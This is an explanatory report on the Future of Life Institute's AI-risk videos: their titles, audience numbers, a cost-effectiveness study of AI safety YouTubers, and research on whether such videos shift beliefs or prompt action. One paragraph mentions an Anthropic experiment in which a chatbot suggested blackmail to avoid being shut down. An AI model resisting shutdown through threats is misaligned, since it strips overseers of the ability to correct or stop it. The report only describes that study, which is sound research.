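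FLI says its warnings come from experts. On the page for its creator funding program, it writes that "top AI experts agree" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and that company leaders discuss the dangers themselves. FLI took the extinction language from a one-sentence statement that scientists and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed in May 2023. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) reported on the statement.

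Both accounts could be true, because a danger can deserve priority without being imminent. Since the summer of 2026, however, some people at the leading companies have gone further than the 2023 statement. In August, Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim said it would be "irresponsible" not to talk about existential risk, according to Fortune (2026). The same article reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds above 10% within one decade. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

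These numbers are personal judgments and do not measure what most researchers believe. But they show that people who build the systems share FLI's central warning, which makes it hard to dismiss as a fringe view. The Post's summary was already slightly oversimplified in April and seems more so now.

FLI's argument about cancer also raises a problem for its warnings about rogue AI. Javorsky says that more intelligence will not quickly overcome the complexity of biology or the lack of good data. The experts in the Post's article similarly say that forecasts of rogue AI underestimate the complexity of the real world. FLI could reply that causing harm takes less knowledge than curing disease, which is often true, but it still needs to explain why the same kinds of obstacles would not slow a hostile superintelligence.

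### Are the titles alarmist?

The videos' titles are harder to defend than their central warning. *AI's first kill and why top experts predict our extinction* (2025), which FLI added to its site that July, misstates what most of the well-known experts believe. By Hinton's estimate, humanity will probably survive the next thirty years. Ten days later FLI added *AI turns $1 into $1,000,000, but ends a life* (2025).

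FLI may not have made either video. Its site names no creator for them and regularly features other people's work. A July 2025 newsletter advertised a "creepy new InsideAI video", and the March 2026 explainer on the Pro-Human Declaration came from the channel Siliconversations. Looking Glass Universe, another independent channel, made at least one video about Javorsky's cancer essay. The web page for *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future* (2025) lists two of the October titles under "Recent videos from FLI", without naming their creators.

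| Title | Date | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| *AI's first kill and why top experts predict our extinction* | July 23, 2025 | Unclear; on FLI's site |
| *AI turns $1 into $1,000,000, but ends a life* | August 2, 2025 | Unclear; on FLI's site |
| *7 Laws To Stop AI From Killing Us All* | October 9, 2025 | Unclear; under "Recent videos from FLI" |
| *ChatGPT in a robot does exactly what experts warned* | October 9, 2025 | Unclear; under "Recent videos from FLI" |
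| *The Embarrassingly Simple Reason AI Can't Cure Cancer* | March 25, 2026 | FLI or a partner |
| *How AI could end democracy forever* | May 13, 2026 | FLI's channel |
| *Why the job market is collapsing* | May 22, 2026 | FLI's channel |

FLI is responsible for choosing to feature all of them, whoever made them. The two that certainly appeared on its own channel are milder than the two from summer 2025, but "collapsing" still presents a forecast as a fact. Another FLI upload from the same month, *Why AI Unemployment Could Resist Worker Adaptation*, makes a more careful claim about the same subject. The cancer title gets the argument backwards, since Javorsky blames complexity, data and incentives together, in an essay that takes over two hours to read aloud.

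Most FLI uploads are much calmer than *AI's first kill*. socialdiscovery.app describes the channel as largely expert interviews and analytical discussions that average an hour. FLI's podcast feed (2026) for the spring includes *Why AI Evaluation Science Can't Keep Up*, in which the researcher Carina Prunkl discusses why systems that solve hard mathematics problems still fail at simple tasks. These interviews fit FLI's stated aim of "evidence-based" risk communication far better than *AI's first kill* does.

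Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel called Species, gave the Post an example of why creators choose frightening titles. He had made a video, unconnected with FLI's channel, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and then it reached 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the research, but it gave viewers a more lurid idea of the experiment. Ordinary news outlets use similar titles. After Coxon's post, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained the main scenarios under a headline that would have suited any of these channels.

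Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Post that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarized the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it. She said the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. Gebru and others had made a related complaint about the pause letter three years earlier. FLI's turn to jobs, chatbots and corporate power partly answers that complaint, but the Digital Media Accelerator adds to the money that worries Hickok.

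## How many people watch, and does watching change anything?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its two *Slaughterbots* films have more than 75 million views combined. In its 2017 annual report, it put the first film alone at about 60 million views across several platforms. The YouTube channel itself has far fewer views. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short videos about AI safety, counted about 17 million for everything FLI had on YouTube, in a comment on Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025).

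Both totals can be right, because most people saw the films outside the channel. Trazzi found that the channel's three most popular videos, the two *Slaughterbots* films and one about nuclear war, had about 12 million views between them. Even if all of those views were of the *Slaughterbots* films, about 63 million of the 75 million views, or five in six, must have come from other channels and social networks. Outsiders can't easily check those numbers, and some networks count a view after a few seconds of automatic playback.

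### Hits and regular viewers

The channel's top three videos drew about 71% of its views. The podcast drew about 1 million, or 6%, and a decade of talks, panels and explainers drew the remaining 4 million or so. FLI has had a few big hits but shows little sign of a large regular audience. Each *Slaughterbots* film passed 2 million views on YouTube within weeks, but few of those viewers seem to have come back for the interviews. FLI counts more than 140 podcast episodes since 2015, which would average about 7,000 views each if they were all on YouTube.

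That figure leaves out people who listen on audio apps. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, a similar AI podcast, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio than from YouTube. Trazzi's count also predates most of the explainers that FLI began posting in mid-2025. According to socialdiscovery.app, FLI posted a video about every ten days over the year to June 2026, or roughly three hours of video a month.

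The Future of Life Institute's channel had 99,100 subscribers in June 2026, according to a stored copy of its page. That is respectable for a nonprofit but modest for a channel with two famous films. AI in Context, a channel that 80,000 Hours started in 2025, gained about 197,000 subscribers from one video.

### Counting minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health charities, which is to compare them by how much good they do per dollar. They began with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

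Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Qa is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and more influential viewers score higher. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest AI safety YouTubers. A video scores 0.25 if an assessor would trade four minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video. Qm is how much the assessor agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. An assessor who wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

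Abramovitch and Chen then divided the result by the cost of the videos. They counted unpaid work at a market wage and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. Some creators sent their own viewing data. For the others, Abramovitch wrote a script that collected views and video lengths from YouTube, and he assumed that people watched 33% of each video on average.

By this measure, good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar spent to promote existing YouTube videos buys about 8 minutes, and that a dollar paid to people at the global average wage would buy 10 minutes of their time. The comparison is biased in the channels' favor, because only their figure includes the quality weights.

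### The mistake about FLI

The spreadsheet listed the "FLI podcast" with 17 million views and a cost of $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that 17 million was the total for the whole channel and the podcast had about 1 million. He guessed that the $500,000 covered five years of podcasting at about $100,000 a year. If so, the entry included the views of the *Slaughterbots* films but not the cost of making them.

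Abramovitch replied two days later that he had done the calculations for the whole channel. FLI had not yet answered his request for data, and he agreed that its figures had "a wide error bar". He did not explain what the $500,000 covered.

Trazzi also doubted that people watch a third of a long podcast. Viewers watched an average of 12% of his own most popular episodes, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his. AI in Context's first two long videos fit that pattern, with viewers watching 29% and 35% of them. The 33% assumption therefore looks reasonable for explainers but too high for hour-long interviews.

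As a rough illustration, suppose the podcast had 1 million views of 60-minute episodes and cost $500,000 in total. If people watched 33% of each episode, they spent 19.8 million minutes on it, or about 40 per dollar. At 12%, that falls to 7.2 million minutes, or about 14 per dollar, which is not much better than buying advertisements. Abramovitch gave FLI's audience a weight of 6 and gave *The Cognitive Revolution* 0.5 for how well it gets its message across. If FLI's podcast deserved both weights and full marks for its message, it would score between 43 and 119, still below the range for good channels.

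The mistake exaggerated FLI's view count by a factor of 17, but it distorted viewing time less because the hit films are short. Twelve million views of eight-minute films, with 33% of each film watched, come to about 32 million minutes. A million podcast views could produce well over half as much viewing time.

The mistake matters more when people rank channels by views alone. Michael Dickens, another commenter, used the same figure of 17 million views to recalculate the results as views per dollar. He put FLI's podcast at 35, level with the much-praised channel Species. With 1 million views, the podcast would get 2 per dollar and drop from near the top of his list of ten to second from last.

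Other entries besides FLI's were doubtful. Trazzi calculated that his TikTok account should have scored 389 instead of 18, although Abramovitch rejected part of that correction because it left out weeks of unpaid work. Miles estimated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, mainly because it overstated his funding and left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. The exact ranking means little with errors this large. Abramovitch called the work a first pass and said it should not cause large shifts in funding.

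### Do other people's channels reach more viewers?

FLI makes its own videos and now also pays independent creators, so it matters which approach brings in more viewers. The best-documented examples come from different dates and are not a fair sample, because successful videos get the most attention.

| Channel or video | Views | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's whole channel | about 17 million | September 2025 |
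| FLI's podcast on YouTube | about 1 million | September 2025 |
| *Writing Doom*, which won FLI's contest | 507,000 | September 2025 |
| Siliconversations, videos on AI safety | about 2 million | September 2025 |
| AI in Context, one video on the *AI 2027* scenario | 8.9 million | December 2025 |
| Species, one video on an Anthropic experiment | 10 million | April 2026 |
| ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 uploads | about 8,000 | 2026 |
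| One of ControlAI's paid collaborations | 1.6 million | 2026 |

The contrast is clearest for ControlAI, where one paid video drew about 200 times as many views as everything on its own channel. FLI's gap is smaller but in the same direction. Siliconversations, an independent channel FLI has funded, got about twice as many views for its AI safety videos as FLI's podcast got on YouTube. An established creator already has subscribers, and YouTube already has data on who likes the channel.

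Outside work can also be cheap per minute watched. William Kiely, a commenter on the study, estimated that viewers had spent 4.6 million minutes on *Writing Doom*, assuming they watched a third of its 27 minutes. That is 228 minutes per dollar of the film's $20,000 prize. But the prize was a reward and may not have covered the film's cost, and FLI paid the winners $70,000 in total. Even if nobody had watched the other five winning entries, FLI would have bought about 65 minutes per dollar, still more than the 14 to 40 in the podcast example.

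A fair test would include the failures. Jamie Harris made this point about the study, which left out channels that had collapsed or never found an audience. The few famous projects FLI has funded don't show how the rest did. Some of the creators might have covered AI risk without FLI's money, in which case FLI can't take credit for all their views.

FLI's own channel has also had more success than ControlAI's. Its three biggest videos drew more views than the AI in Context video, without a large base of subscribers. Expensive production does not guarantee a good return. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the study, but it spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined, and came eighth on cost-effectiveness. 80,000 Hours gave Abramovitch an estimate of about $126,000 for AI in Context's *AI 2027* video, including staff time. Paying established creators is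 probably the more reliable way to reach people month after month, but FLI's largest audiences came from films that people wanted to share.

### From watching to acting

Viewing time may be the wrong measure. One commenter, lilly, compared it to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out, which matters only if fewer people get malaria. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, wrote that YouTube measures exposure and gives no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds. He thought the study was really about cost per view.

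Critics also questioned whether every minute is worth the same. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The formula scores the second option higher, at 240 million minutes against 200 million. Dickens thought the hundredth minute somebody watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch agreed that extra minutes are worth less, but only slightly less, and asked when a video of a minute or less had ever led anyone to act. Matt Brooks answered that almost nobody acts because of any single video, and that a short one can still be useful if it leads YouTube or TikTok to recommend more on the subject.

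This disagreement affects how one judges FLI. A long interview with a researcher may be a good way to inform a few thousand people who already work on AI risk, but it is a bad way to introduce millions to the subject. Chen listed both aims, along with persuading people to act, as ways for a video to have an impact.

The best evidence that watching leads to action comes from the channel Siliconversations. In May 2025 it released a video urging viewers to email their political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. Trazzi, who had spoken to ControlAI's staff, said the video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A ControlAI collaboration with Rational Animations drew about 1.4 million views, roughly 18 times as many, but far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed this to the whole Siliconversations video being about sending the email, while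 the other video was about AI risk in general.

People did at least send the emails after watching, though the emails do not show whether any politician changed position. FLI's interviews and fiction films rarely include such a simple request. Other channels also find it hard to tell whether their videos lead people to act. 80,000 Hours wrote in late 2025 that it had no good data on whether its videos changed what people did, and guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. In a later post, the AI in Context team said it had tried harder to make the next steps clear and had built a web page to help viewers find them.

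The evidence that videos influence careers is mostly anecdotal. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch met most of the respondents at a few gatherings, so their answers show that videos can influence careers but not how often they do.

### Do the videos change beliefs?

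Several researchers have tested whether material about AI risk changes people's minds, but none of the studies described here used an FLI video. The closest work comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of these risks and so has an interest in finding that awareness campaigns work.

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the group's first study, by Alexia Georgiadis. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants, and divided them among ten surveys of 50 people. Each participant answered questions about human extinction, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and then answered again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the most likely causes of extinction, and 40% added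 AI to their list or moved it higher afterwards. That share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

Videos raised the extinction estimates by about 5 points more than articles did. That is encouraging for FLI, although the videos were a clip of Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings. Participants also said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

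In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study, which tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Two of the items were close to FLI's message at the time. One was a CNN interview in which Stuart Russell, who had the idea for *Slaughterbots*, explained why AI experiments should pause. The other was a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus about a six-month pause, which FLI's open letter had requested the month before. Of the participants shown each interview, 48% became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, and average estimates of the risk rose by about 9 points. Concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 1.5 points after the Russell interview and 1.3 after the Marcus interview.

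*The Economist*'s item did slightly better on awareness, at 52%, and two from Fox News did worst, at around 30%. With 50 people in each group, the gap between 52% and 48% is only two people. The larger gap with Fox fits the group's suggestion that people respond more to sources they trust, but the items also differed in content and length.

Both studies probably overstate the effect that videos have on YouTube viewers. Neither had a control group that watched something unrelated, and a person who sees a video about AI and extinction between two identical questions can guess what the researchers are looking for. Paid participants are also more likely to finish a video than people who come across it at home. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first study, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated. Neither study followed participants over time, though Otto cited earlier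 research in which about half of such effects lasted.

Other audiences may be harder to persuade, or already convinced. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts about safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They nevertheless liked most of the texts and rated an excerpt by Russell highest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. After the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for extinction or severe loss of human power if AI development went on unimpeded. People who choose to attend such a talk probably differ from those who come across *Slaughterbots*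 in a social media feed.

Public awareness of AI risk has grown. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which was online by March 2026. The group calls its method rough and puts little weight on the 24% alone. FLI's videos may have contributed to the rise, but so may ChatGPT, the pause letter, news coverage and many other channels, and the surveys don't show how much each contributed.

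Awareness also doesn't always lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper written with the Seismic Foundation, cites *The Day After*, *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish* as films that drew attention to an issue and mobilized the public. That supports part of FLI's case for storytelling. But the paper's summary concludes that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is a nearer harm, such as losing a job. If that is right, FLI's 2026 videos about work may move more people to act than its videos about extinction, even if fewer people watch them.
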